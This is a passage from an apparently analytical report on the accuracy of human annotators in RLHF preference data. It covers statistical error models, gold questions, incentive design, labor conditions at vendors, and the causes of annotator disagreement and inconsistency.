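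Gold questions are the simplest way to estimate these accuracies. Snow and colleagues used the experts' answers as gold and recorded how each annotator responded to each kind of item. Weighting votes by these records, instead of counting them equally, raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and by 3.4 points when they put events in order. These gains probably overstate the method's practical benefit, because each set of weights drew on expert answers to 95% of the items, and a developer with that many expert answers would hardly need a crowd.

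With fewer gold questions, the estimates become rough. An annotator who is right 70% of the time could easily get from 10 to 18 right out of 20. Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus five points takes more than 300 questions per person. Twenty questions are enough to catch somebody who clicks at random, but too few to rank competent people. The gold answers also have to come from somebody who understands what the developer wants, and the gold questions in OpenAI's 2019 project were weak on this point.

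### Estimating errors without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where several observers may report differently on the same patient.

In their model, every item has a true label that nobody sees, and every annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of each response for each true label. The table holds more information than a single accuracy figure. For example, a cautious annotator might mark only half of all unsafe answers as unsafe but almost never mark a safe answer as unsafe. Her "unsafe" labels are therefore very probably right, but her "safe" labels are much weaker evidence.

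Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in modern notation. If π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and θⱼ(k, v) is the chance that annotator j responds v to such an item, then

P(true label is k, and the annotators respond v₁, v₂, …) = π(k) × θ₁(k, v₁) × θ₂(k, v₂) × …

Multiplying the chances together is only correct if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The estimation then alternates between labels and annotators:

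1. Take the majority vote as a provisional true label for each item.
2. Count how often each annotator gave each response to each provisional label. These counts give the error tables and the shares π(k).
3. Use the formula to recalculate how probable each label is for every item.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, and repeat until the figures settle.

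Suppose annotators A, B and C mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe. To keep the arithmetic short, assume half the answers are safe and each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds, so a single accuracy figure can replace each annotator's error table. The last column shows the values the calculation converges to.

| Votes | Items | Majority sides with | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 | Everyone | 99% likely that they are right |
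| A against B and C | 11 | B and C | 78% likely that A is right |
| B against A and C | 21 | A and C | 95% likely that A and C are right |
| C against A and B | 21 | A and B | 95% likely that A and B are right |

At first, the majority vote serves as the truth. A matches it on 89 items, and B and C match it on 79 each. With those accuracies, A has a 36% chance of being right on the 11 items where A disagrees with B and C. Because the majority answer is no longer treated as certain on those items, the next round lowers the accuracy estimates for B and C, and A's chance rises to 46%. In the third round it passes 50%. The estimates settle at 95% for A and 70% for each of the others, and A's answer replaces the majority answer on all 11 items.

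The evidence for this is in the agreement rates. A agrees with B on 68 items and with C on 68, but B and C agree on only 58, as expected if A is accurate and the other two make unrelated mistakes. If B and C tended to make the same mistakes, their agreement could be mistaken for accuracy. The final labels are identical to A's, so B and C contributed only evidence that A was the most accurate. If the assumptions hold, these labels are 95% correct, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

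Pullin and colleagues note that the standard calculation for this method often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. An annotator who happens to make no mistakes on a few items can then outvote everyone else. Their software prevents this by starting as if each annotator had already judged eight items of each kind and got 60% of them right.

A more basic problem is that some items are harder than others. Dawid and Skene's model adjusts only for the annotators, so Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add item difficulty. Difficulty matters even for simple voting. Suppose half the items are easy and annotators label them correctly 90% of the time, while on the other half they guess and are right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy is 70%. If they were 70% accurate on every item, five votes would give 83.7% accuracy, but with this mix five votes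 give about 75%, and more votes can't raise it much higher.

### A second opinion or a new item?

Paying for repeated judgments of the same item leaves less money for new items. Sheng and colleagues studied this trade-off with 12 existing datasets, on subjects such as mushrooms and spam email. They hid the true labels and simulated annotators who were right with a fixed probability. They trained a simple classifier on the noisy labels and tested it on items with correct labels.

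When the simulated annotators were right 60% of the time and the classifier already had 100 mushrooms to train on, more labels for those mushrooms improved it more than the same number of labels for new ones. When annotators were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 mushrooms, labeling new ones helped more. Repeated labeling is therefore most useful when labels are often wrong and the training set already covers a good range of examples.

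The price of an item also matters. When a new item cost three times as much as a label, and annotators were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per item produced better classifiers for the same money on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Sheng and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on which items a developer chooses to label again. Choosing the items with the most divided votes wasted most of the budget on a few items. If annotators are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about the answer, but the votes will stay divided however many more are collected. At the same accuracy, three identical votes look settled but are wrong 23% of the time. A better rule combined how uncertain the true label still was, given the votes so far, with how uncertain the classifier's prediction was. With this rule, average accuracy over the 12 datasets was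 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every item received the same number of labels.

All of these annotators were simulated, with equal skill and independent errors. Sheng and colleagues expected real annotators to differ in skill and make correlated errors, and wanted to repeat the experiments with people.

### Why preference data are an awkward fit

For preference comparisons, the trade-off usually favors labeling new items over relabeling old ones. A model can write two more answers in seconds, and most of the expense is the annotator's time, which a second judgment would double. But when each item gets only one judgment, as most comparisons did in OpenAI's Reddit and InstructGPT projects, majority voting is impossible and there is no disagreement from which to estimate error tables.

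Supporters of the crowd view can reply that training a reward model also pools judgments. Suppose careful annotators would prefer one kind of answer 80% of the time, but a random 30% of all records show the wrong choice. The records then favor that kind of answer 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. The reward model still learns which kind of answer is better, although it underestimates the gap and needs more data to detect it. The argument depends on the errors being random.

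A developer could also have several people judge a small share of the items, as OpenAI did with 10% to 20% of the Reddit work, and use those items to estimate each annotator's accuracy. It could then give less weight to unreliable annotators' judgments on the remaining items, though with only one judgment per item, it could not tell which were wrong.

Error tables are also less informative for preferences than for categories such as safe and unsafe. In a comparison, the true label can only be "the first answer is better" or "the second answer is better", and the answers are normally shown in random order. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will therefore appear to make scattered mistakes, because the table doesn't record length.

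Finally, the calculations are valid only if there is a right answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that majority voting is often appropriate when annotators stand in for the developer, and defensible when they report on a matter of fact. If they are supposed to represent a divided public, a majority vote erases the disagreement, which is part of what the developer wants to know. There is a separate dispute over how many alignment questions have a right answer.

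### Anthropic's crowd in 2022

For an early chatbot, Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparisons from crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Chalkidis treats the paper as part of the main public documentation for the first version of Claude.

Annotators chatted with a model about anything they liked and picked the better of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the worse one. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful and gave some examples, but mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

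The researchers looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not select annotators for agreement. They later compared their own choices with the annotators' on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. Corrected for chance, this is a kappa of 0.26, about half the 0.54 that OpenAI's managed annotators reached on Reddit summaries. But the tasks were very different, and open-ended conversation is probably harder to judge.

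Agreement also understates accuracy when both researchers and annotators make mistakes. If the researchers were right 80% of the time and errors were independent, 63% agreement would mean the annotators were right about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.63).

Bai and colleagues defended their approach by appealing to diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd". They hoped that a large, varied dataset would give about as good a return on its cost as a smaller, intensively checked one. They never collected the smaller dataset, so the comparison is untested. The best evidence in their favor is that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it was trained on such annotators' choices. One would expect this if training averages out individual mistakes. The difference was small, though, and Bai and colleagues suspected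 that the 320 examples used to measure it were unrepresentative.

Bai and colleagues had tried more conventional checks. Gold questions were hard to use because every conversation was different and the models kept changing. The researchers also asked annotators to review each other's conversations, but those who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the answers were harder to tell apart. Filtering on those scores would have penalized the most ambitious annotators. The researchers concluded that they had achieved their results "without sophisticated data quality controls".

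The project still selected its workers and managed some of them closely, rather than relying on an anonymous crowd. About 30 selected annotators received the priority work, and researchers talked with them daily on Slack to announce tasks and discuss hard cases. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers recruited only US-based workers with the "Master" qualification, because spot checks suggested that the general and international pools produced considerably worse data. Much of this could also be used as evidence for direct management.

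Averaging did not remove every fault. Annotators often preferred answers with broken web addresses. On a separate test, the reward model made three confident mistakes, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. Researchers had written at least the worst of these misleading answers themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data. But if annotators seldom check facts, collecting more of their judgments will not teach a reward model to check them.

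### Scoring users who have no employer

OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own questions, but nobody instructs or pays them, and many may click without reading. OpenAI can't insert gold questions, which have known answers, because users choose what to ask, and it can't make them repeat a judgment.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Somebody who reads the answers should prefer the stronger model's more often, while somebody who clicks at random will choose each about half the time. If μ is the rate at which people in general prefer the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

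P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

With μ at 70%, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. Cai and Li estimate attentiveness for each user with the same kind of alternating calculation that Dawid and Skene used, and train only on the choices of users above a cutoff. They report that this filtering improved the trained model. The method needs many judgments from each user, but not several of each item. After 20 comparisons, an attentive user would have picked the stronger model about 14 times and a random clicker about 10 times, a difference that luck alone could explain. After 100, the expected counts are 70 and 50, which are much easier to tell apart.

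Clicks alone are not enough to estimate μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ, so some trusted annotators are still necessary. With fifty such judgments, the margin of error would be about 13 points. An error in the estimate would not change the ranking of users, but it could move many of them across the cutoff.

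In their main analysis, Cai and Li also assume that μ is the same for everyone. They suggest grouping users or accounting for their questions when it varies. Without such an adjustment, a careful reader who often prefers the weaker model's style would get the same score as someone who clicks at random, and the filter would remove both.

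## The case that pay, deadlines and subcontracting shape the labels

Labor researchers and worker organizations tend to think an annotator's accuracy depends heavily on the job. Someone who judges well with twenty minutes and a manager who answers questions may judge badly with five minutes and a threat of removal. Dawid and Skene's method, by contrast, treats accuracy as a personal trait by giving each annotator a fixed error table. On the labor researchers' view, labels partly reflect working conditions. Labels from crowd platforms, vendors and in-house teams would then differ mainly because annotators are treated differently, and a developer could get bad labels from its own team by managing it like a bad vendor.

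### How a working condition becomes a label

The simplest argument is that piece pay rewards rushing. Suppose a comparison pays $1 and takes four minutes to do properly. A careful annotator earns $15 an hour, while one who skims both answers in two minutes earns $30, as long as nobody notices. Skimming requires a quick rule, such as picking the longer answer, and the reward model then learns that rule.

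Time limits can have the same effect on workers paid by the hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 long interviews. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These answers are relevant to label quality, but they are workers' impressions, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Other results cover only working conditions, such as the median pay of $15 an hour and the finding that just 30% of respondents were paid while waiting for tasks.

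Dzieza's 2026 feature, in the Chinese version by 科技迷M, describes how two workers responded to a shrinking time limit. A retail specialist had to write requests that a model could not answer. Her limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, and she began asking chatbots for help, which vendors forbid. Chris, a television writer working for Mercor, feared that managers would remove him for being slow. He switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he ran over. His labels may have been as good as before, because he still spent the time he needed. But the vendor's records would then show people finishing within the limit, which could justify cutting it again.

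Annotators may also stop trying if good work earns them nothing extra. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. About a third described problems caused by conflicting rewards. One recalled a health worker in India who lost interest in collecting good data because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month either way. In another project, doctors cut 25% to 30% of recordings so short that they were useless. A few practitioners said field workers had made up data when paid by the task or not at all.

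This is closer to evidence about data quality, since the practitioners had seen the faulty records. But the percentages are the share of interviewees who mentioned a problem, not the share of records that were bad, and most interviewees used the data rather than collected it. Their projects were in fields such as medicine, farming and wildlife protection, not chatbots. Generous pay also sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data.

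Fear of losing work can also lead annotators to guess what the client wants. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 workers and one in Sofia with about 60 freelancers, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. In Buenos Aires, a team was classifying vehicles at a gas station for a prospective client, which was trying out several companies and had let them choose the categories. The team worried about what the client expected, and the analyst in charge of quality said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." A reviewer recalled an earlier project on which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then decided she had been wrong all along.

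Such deference is useful when the client's judgment defines the right answer, as in OpenAI's Reddit project. It does harm when annotators guess wrong about what the client wants. It also does harm when the client wants an independent opinion on, for example, whether an answer is true or offensive, because annotators who are afraid to contradict the client withhold theirs.

When annotators aren't told what their labels are for, they have a harder time guessing how to handle cases the instructions don't cover. The team in Sofia outlined damage in photographs of cars and graded its severity. Ali, who briefed the other annotators and checked their work, did not know the purpose of the labels. Only the founder had a rough idea that insurers might use them to process claims. An annotator who knows about that use can reason about whether a faint scratch matters when the instructions don't mention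 it. Miceli and colleagues documented the lack of information but did not check whether it led to wrong labels. However, the founder told the researchers that problems came less from laziness than from people interpreting the task differently.

Subcontracting adds people between an annotator with a question and somebody who can answer it. In Buenos Aires, questions went to a reviewer, then a team leader, then the quality department, and then the client's contact person. Some companies also pass part of a large job to another company. When the deadline is short, somebody along the way may be tempted to guess the answer.

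For a face-recognition project, a client told the Sofia team to label each face as Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no obvious place for people from the Middle East, where the company's annotators came from. Yet Ali said nobody had asked him anything about the project. An intern thought the categories were too complicated to explain across a language barrier, and suspected that clients preferred a company that didn't ask too many questions. This case is the study's best evidence about labels, because the researchers could see the crude categories going into the data.

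### Hidden effort at two levels

Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is mistreated. A buyer who can't see how hard a seller works has to pay for something visible, and the seller may then put less effort into the rest. This problem, called moral hazard, occurs twice when a developer buys from a vendor, because the developer can't see how carefully the vendor checks its data and the vendor can't see how carefully annotators read.

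Suppose a vendor sells 10,000 comparisons at $10 each, and 10% of them are careless. Having a second person check them all would cost $2 each, or $20,000. The developer inspects 5% of the delivery and refuses to pay for the roughly 50 bad comparisons it finds, so the vendor loses about $500, far less than checking would cost. Checking makes financial sense for the vendor only if the developer would reject the whole delivery over a bad sample or take its next contract elsewhere. Losing a contract is a serious threat to a vendor such as Mercor, which gets most of its revenue from a few AI developers, but the threat discourages only faults that the developer can detect.

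Careless preference comparisons are particularly hard to detect, because careful people disagree too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give paid annotators the same attentiveness score η that Cai and Li use for chatbot users, here the share of items judged carefully. If an expert judges the same items, then

P(annotator agrees with expert) = 1/2 + cη/2

where c measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. Say that careful people and the expert would each pick the more popular answer 75% of the time. Then c is 0.25. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert on 62.5% of items, and one who is careful half the time agrees on about 56%. To tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the expert would have to judge about 670 items.

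The outlook is only somewhat better with real preference data. On three of four public datasets, even an ideal checker would need 100 to 500 items per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. For an annotator who produces 1,000 comparisons a week, weekly checks would mean redoing 10% to 50% of the work. According to the paper, a company that could afford this could hire the experts to annotate instead.

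The paper proposes showing annotators some items twice. The chance of getting the same answer both times is

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2

where δ is the share of items on which even a careful person's second answer is effectively a guess. If δ is 0.2, somebody who is always careful repeats their answer 90% of the time, and somebody who is careful half the time repeats it 70% of the time. About 40 repeated items are enough to distinguish them. The method can catch random clicking, but not a shortcut that somebody applies every time, such as picking the longer answer.

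### Paying for correct answers

A vendor can also pay a bonus for accuracy on gold questions. Suppose a batch of 100 comparisons contains 10 gold questions, and an annotator who gets at least 8 of them right earns $60 on top of a fixed base payment. Careful reading takes three hours longer than clicking at random, and the annotator values that time at $15 an hour. A careful judgment on a gold question is right 90% of the time, and a random one 50%.

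| Share judged carefully | Accuracy on gold questions | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of extra time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | $3.28 | $0 | $3.28 |
| Half | 70% | 38% | $22.97 | $22.50 | $0.47 |
| Seven-eighths | 85% | 82% | $49.21 | $39.38 | $9.84 |
| All | 90% | 93% | $55.79 | $45.00 | $10.79 |

Reading everything carefully is the annotator's best choice here. With a bonus below about $51, the annotator would do better to click at random, so a bonus that small would not produce any extra effort.

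Adding gold questions may not solve the problem, because annotators can adapt. Suppose the vendor combines ten batches and pays a single $600 bonus for at least 80 right answers on the 100 gold questions. An annotator who reads everything carefully is now almost certain to pass. Skipping the careful reading on one item in eight saves time worth about $56 and still leaves a 93% chance of passing. It lowers the expected bonus by about $40, so the annotator gains by skipping, which was not true with ten questions. The vendor therefore has to raise the pass mark as its measurements improve.

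Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, prove a general version of this. They measure how far the developer's payoff falls short of what it would be if the developer could observe annotators' effort directly. With n gold questions and an all-or-nothing bonus, this shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n). If annotators did not adjust their effort, the risk of misjudging them would fall exponentially with n. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that a payment rising steadily with measured quality reduces the shortfall faster, as 1/n.

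The gold questions must have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. In a test with 90 annotators on the crowd platform Prolific, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared such questions with obvious attention checks, which told people which option to select. The realistic questions better separated annotators who did well on the remaining items from those who did badly. This shows that good gold questions help identify careful people, but not how much a bonus improves anyone's work. The method also chooses questions on which an existing reward model is most confident. If that model wrongly favors long answers, the bonus could reward annotators who do the same.

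### Does higher pay buy accuracy?

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, published in 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay made people do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. But paying by quota instead of an equivalent piece rate produced better work for less money.

Later experiments also found that the way people are paid matters more than the amount. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus for good work did not by itself affect quality or effort. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, both rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. This suggests that cutting pay during a project is riskier than offering a low rate from the start. Katya, the writer in Dzieza's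 feature, saw her hourly rate drop by $8 when she moved to a nearly identical but harder project.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some of the Mechanical Turk tasks they tested. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) describes a study in which John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared many kinds of incentive. Social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect. The two best financial schemes added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08, an improvement of nearly a quarter. One of them penalized people for disagreeing with others. Such a penalty encourages care when most people who try will find the right answer, but it also gives annotators a financial reason to repeat a common mistake.

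These experiments are the strongest evidence that conditions affect accuracy, because the researchers changed the conditions and measured the work. They also weaken the simple claim that low pay produces bad labels. But they used short tasks and small sums, and mostly tested how hard people work once they have taken a job. A vendor that pays more may also attract better-qualified people and keep them longer.

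### When a vendor's checks fail

The best-known report of failed quality control at a vendor concerns Scale AI's work for Google, which included a program called Bulba Experts that was meant to employ specialists to train Google's models. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and summarized by Landymore in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, spam flooded the program between March 2023 and April 2024, with contributors submitting gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, that nobody verified contributors' degrees, and that some spammers returned after removal by disguising their location. One former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in a single team.

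Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne, quoted by Arnold in *AI Management* (2025), said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Scale may have received a lot of spam and still removed most of it. The published accounts do not establish how much bad data Google received or whether it affected a model. They do suggest that a contract requiring experts does little good if nobody checks who does the work.

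Other reports about Google's suppliers are often cited in the same debate but have less to do with data quality. In 2023, contract workers at Appen and Accenture told Bloomberg that they had to review answers from Google's chatbot Bard very quickly, with complicated instructions, for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Google replied that it tested its products rigorously and had other ways to improve them besides these ratings (Fortune, 2023). Neither account compares the ratings with those of people who had more time.

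### The missing measurements

Critics can fairly object that most of this research never measures label errors, and that bad conditions may be unjust and still produce good data. Mechanical Turk is a useful test because its workers have long faced low pay and little protection. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (Fowler, Jiao and Pitts, 2022) cites an analysis in which only 4% of 2,676 workers earned more than $7.25 an hour. Requesters can also keep the data from work they reject and refuse to pay for.

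Yet Fowler and colleagues conclude that studies have generally found these workers' data to be good. In several studies, the workers' answers were about as reliable as those of students or commercial survey panels, though some other studies found them less attentive. Conditions may not be uniformly bad either, since most of the more than 4,000 US workers in one survey did not find the work stressful. Fowler and colleagues analyzed comments from 1,369 workers about what frustrated them, so their own study is evidence about working conditions rather than the accuracy of the data.

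Defenders of the labor view can answer that psychology surveys are a poor guide to alignment work. Surveys often ask for opinions or reactions, while annotators may have to check the facts in a long answer or spend hours writing a rubric, tasks that leave more room for shortcuts. Raising pay would not remove the other pressures. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals who earn $150 an hour or more from AI training and are still easily replaced.

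The evidence is stronger for some of these causal chains than for others. Experiments show that how workers are paid, and whether their pay is cut, can change the quality of simple work. Fieldwork shows managers passing a client's categories to annotators who do not question them. The claims about secrecy and lost questions are plausible but rest mainly on interviews. Tight deadlines probably do the most obvious damage when a task requires checking facts, but the main evidence for this is workers' own reports that they need more time.

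Vendors could cheaply test whether shorter deadlines lower label quality. When a vendor cuts a time limit from eight hours to five, it could keep the old limit for a random half of its annotators and have reviewers score everyone's work without knowing which group produced it. The vendor would also have to count unpaid hours, because annotators like Chris, who hide the extra time they need, would otherwise make the shorter limit look harmless.

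## The case that the question matters more than the employer

Even well-managed annotators disagree when a question has no clear answer. In OpenAI's Reddit project, 22 judgments of one pair of summaries split evenly. Both summaries described a choice between revisiting childhood places and seeing new ones on a road trip, and one also included a question about the best route. For another pair, about dating a married man, all 22 judgments favored the clear summary over the garbled one. The employer and the task were the same for both pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue from such cases in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that agreement depends heavily on how much the two texts differ in quality.

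Some researchers conclude that much apparent annotator error begins with the question. The instructions may leave "helpful" undefined, the annotator may lack a fact needed to judge, or people may want different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, sorts the causes into the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear wording) and the annotators (their backgrounds, preferences and mistakes). If most disagreement comes from the data and the task, a developer that moves a project from a crowd platform to an in-house team will still have most of the same problems.

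### The same annotators under three protocols

The cleanest test comes from the AI company Skywork, which built reward models from public preference comparisons, many with unreliable labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, checked a portion of these labels. In one experiment, the same annotators worked through three batches of comparisons, using a different protocol for each.

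For the first batch, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had AI-written notes on each pair, which gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the third, they followed Skywork's full protocol, which required them to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants as long as they made the final judgment themselves.

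Liu and colleagues then measured how much each batch improved a reward model they had already trained. The scores are averages over standard tests of reward models.

| What annotators worked with | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new batch | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

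The smaller gains are uncertain. The batches contained different comparisons, and reward models trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, and the notes added only 0.7 points to it. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is too much for differences between the batches to explain. So the experiment is better evidence that annotators lacked information than that they lacked clear criteria.

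In another Skywork check with a similar result, Liu and colleagues had some already verified pairs labeled again. On objective pairs, people without AI tools matched the verified label 81% of the time, compared with 87% for people and AI together. On subjective pairs, the rates were 76% and 77%. The tools helped when there was something to look up but made almost no difference on matters of taste. The comparison favors the tools somewhat, because annotators had used them to produce the verified labels.

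The wording may not account for all of the experiment's gain. The AI assistants may have supplied some of the judgment as well as the facts. The annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better, which may explain part of the gain. Liu and colleagues found that even trained annotators were unsure about many comparisons, for instance when a user's request was vague and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words.

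### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagree, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. For MultiPref, 189 people recruited through the crowd platform Prolific compared the answers directly. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people recruited through Scale AI scored answers individually from 1 to 5. Excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

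The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes. The table shows the main ones. A disagreement can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref (crowd platform) | HelpSteer2 (vendor) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Vague request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
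| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets, and vague requests mattered about equally in both, as this view would predict. The samples were small, so gaps of about ten points mean little. The table's two kinds of disagreement over refusals occurred only in MultiPref, presumably because its prompts raised safety questions more often. Disagreements over whether the model should comply or refuse were rare in both datasets (5% and 4%).

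The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers without asking the annotators, which weakens the evidence. If one annotator prefers a long answer because it is thorough and another picks the short one to save reading time, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste about length. Some of the 38% and 44% could therefore come from the shortcuts that labor researchers blame on deadlines and piece pay. The table also omits mistakes that all the annotators made, since those cause no disagreement.

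Clearer guidelines might remove some of these disagreements. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers tested their guidelines on about 50 items, answered annotators' questions and revised the rules. Five people then labeled each item independently, and they still disagreed on borderline cases. The researchers argue that unclear guidelines did not cause the disagreements, because all five people chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, since five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

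Dropping every contested item would be a mistake, though. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on different sets of 2,000 comparisons from the Reddit project. The model trained on the set with the least agreement was the worst, but one trained on a mixture of agreement levels did better than the one trained on the set with the most agreement, probably because the easy comparisons taught the model only obvious differences.

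### Answers without a settled preference

An annotator may also have no opinion for the question to measure. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart may give almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens in alignment data too. In two datasets, they looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice. In one, PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators in the United States rate how harmful it would be to answer various prompts.

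One PRISM annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help three times, and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first annotator's ratings carry no information, because nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting. In the second case, they think the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have weighed those impressions differently each time.

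They found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart. By their reading, 25 involved no real preference and 14 involved a preference formed on the spot. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear, because they give 20% in their main results and 55% in an appendix for the same cutoff. In PluriHarms, they identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Annotators' ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

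Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this test, they measured inconsistency differently, counting annotators as inconsistent if their ratings of prompts on one theme, such as privacy, varied nearly as much as their ratings of randomly chosen prompts.

This measure can make careful annotators look inconsistent. Suppose one annotator rates every privacy prompt 80 and every finance prompt 30, while another rates the mild prompts on each theme 20 and the serious ones 90. The first looks perfectly consistent and the second looks no better than random, even though the second pays more attention to the content of each prompt.

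The size of the effect is also uncertain. The appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators, whose majorities can easily change on close cases. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half had a different majority on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half had a different majority on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, or report how many majorities would change after removing half the annotators at random.

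The consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, which is a less ambiguous result. Dropping the other half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. That would improve the data only if the stricter annotators were right, and their consistency does not show that they were. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

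In the study, annotators' age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not fix the problem by recruiting a different kind of person. Different pay or deadlines might still help, but the study did not test them.

### When annotators copy the instructions

Instructions can also make annotators' work too similar. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of test questions that crowdworkers had written for language models. The instructions for each dataset included sample questions, and on average 72.7% of the samples followed one simple pattern, as did 60.5% of the questions that crowdworkers then wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the samples and 59% of the finished questions began "What is the name".

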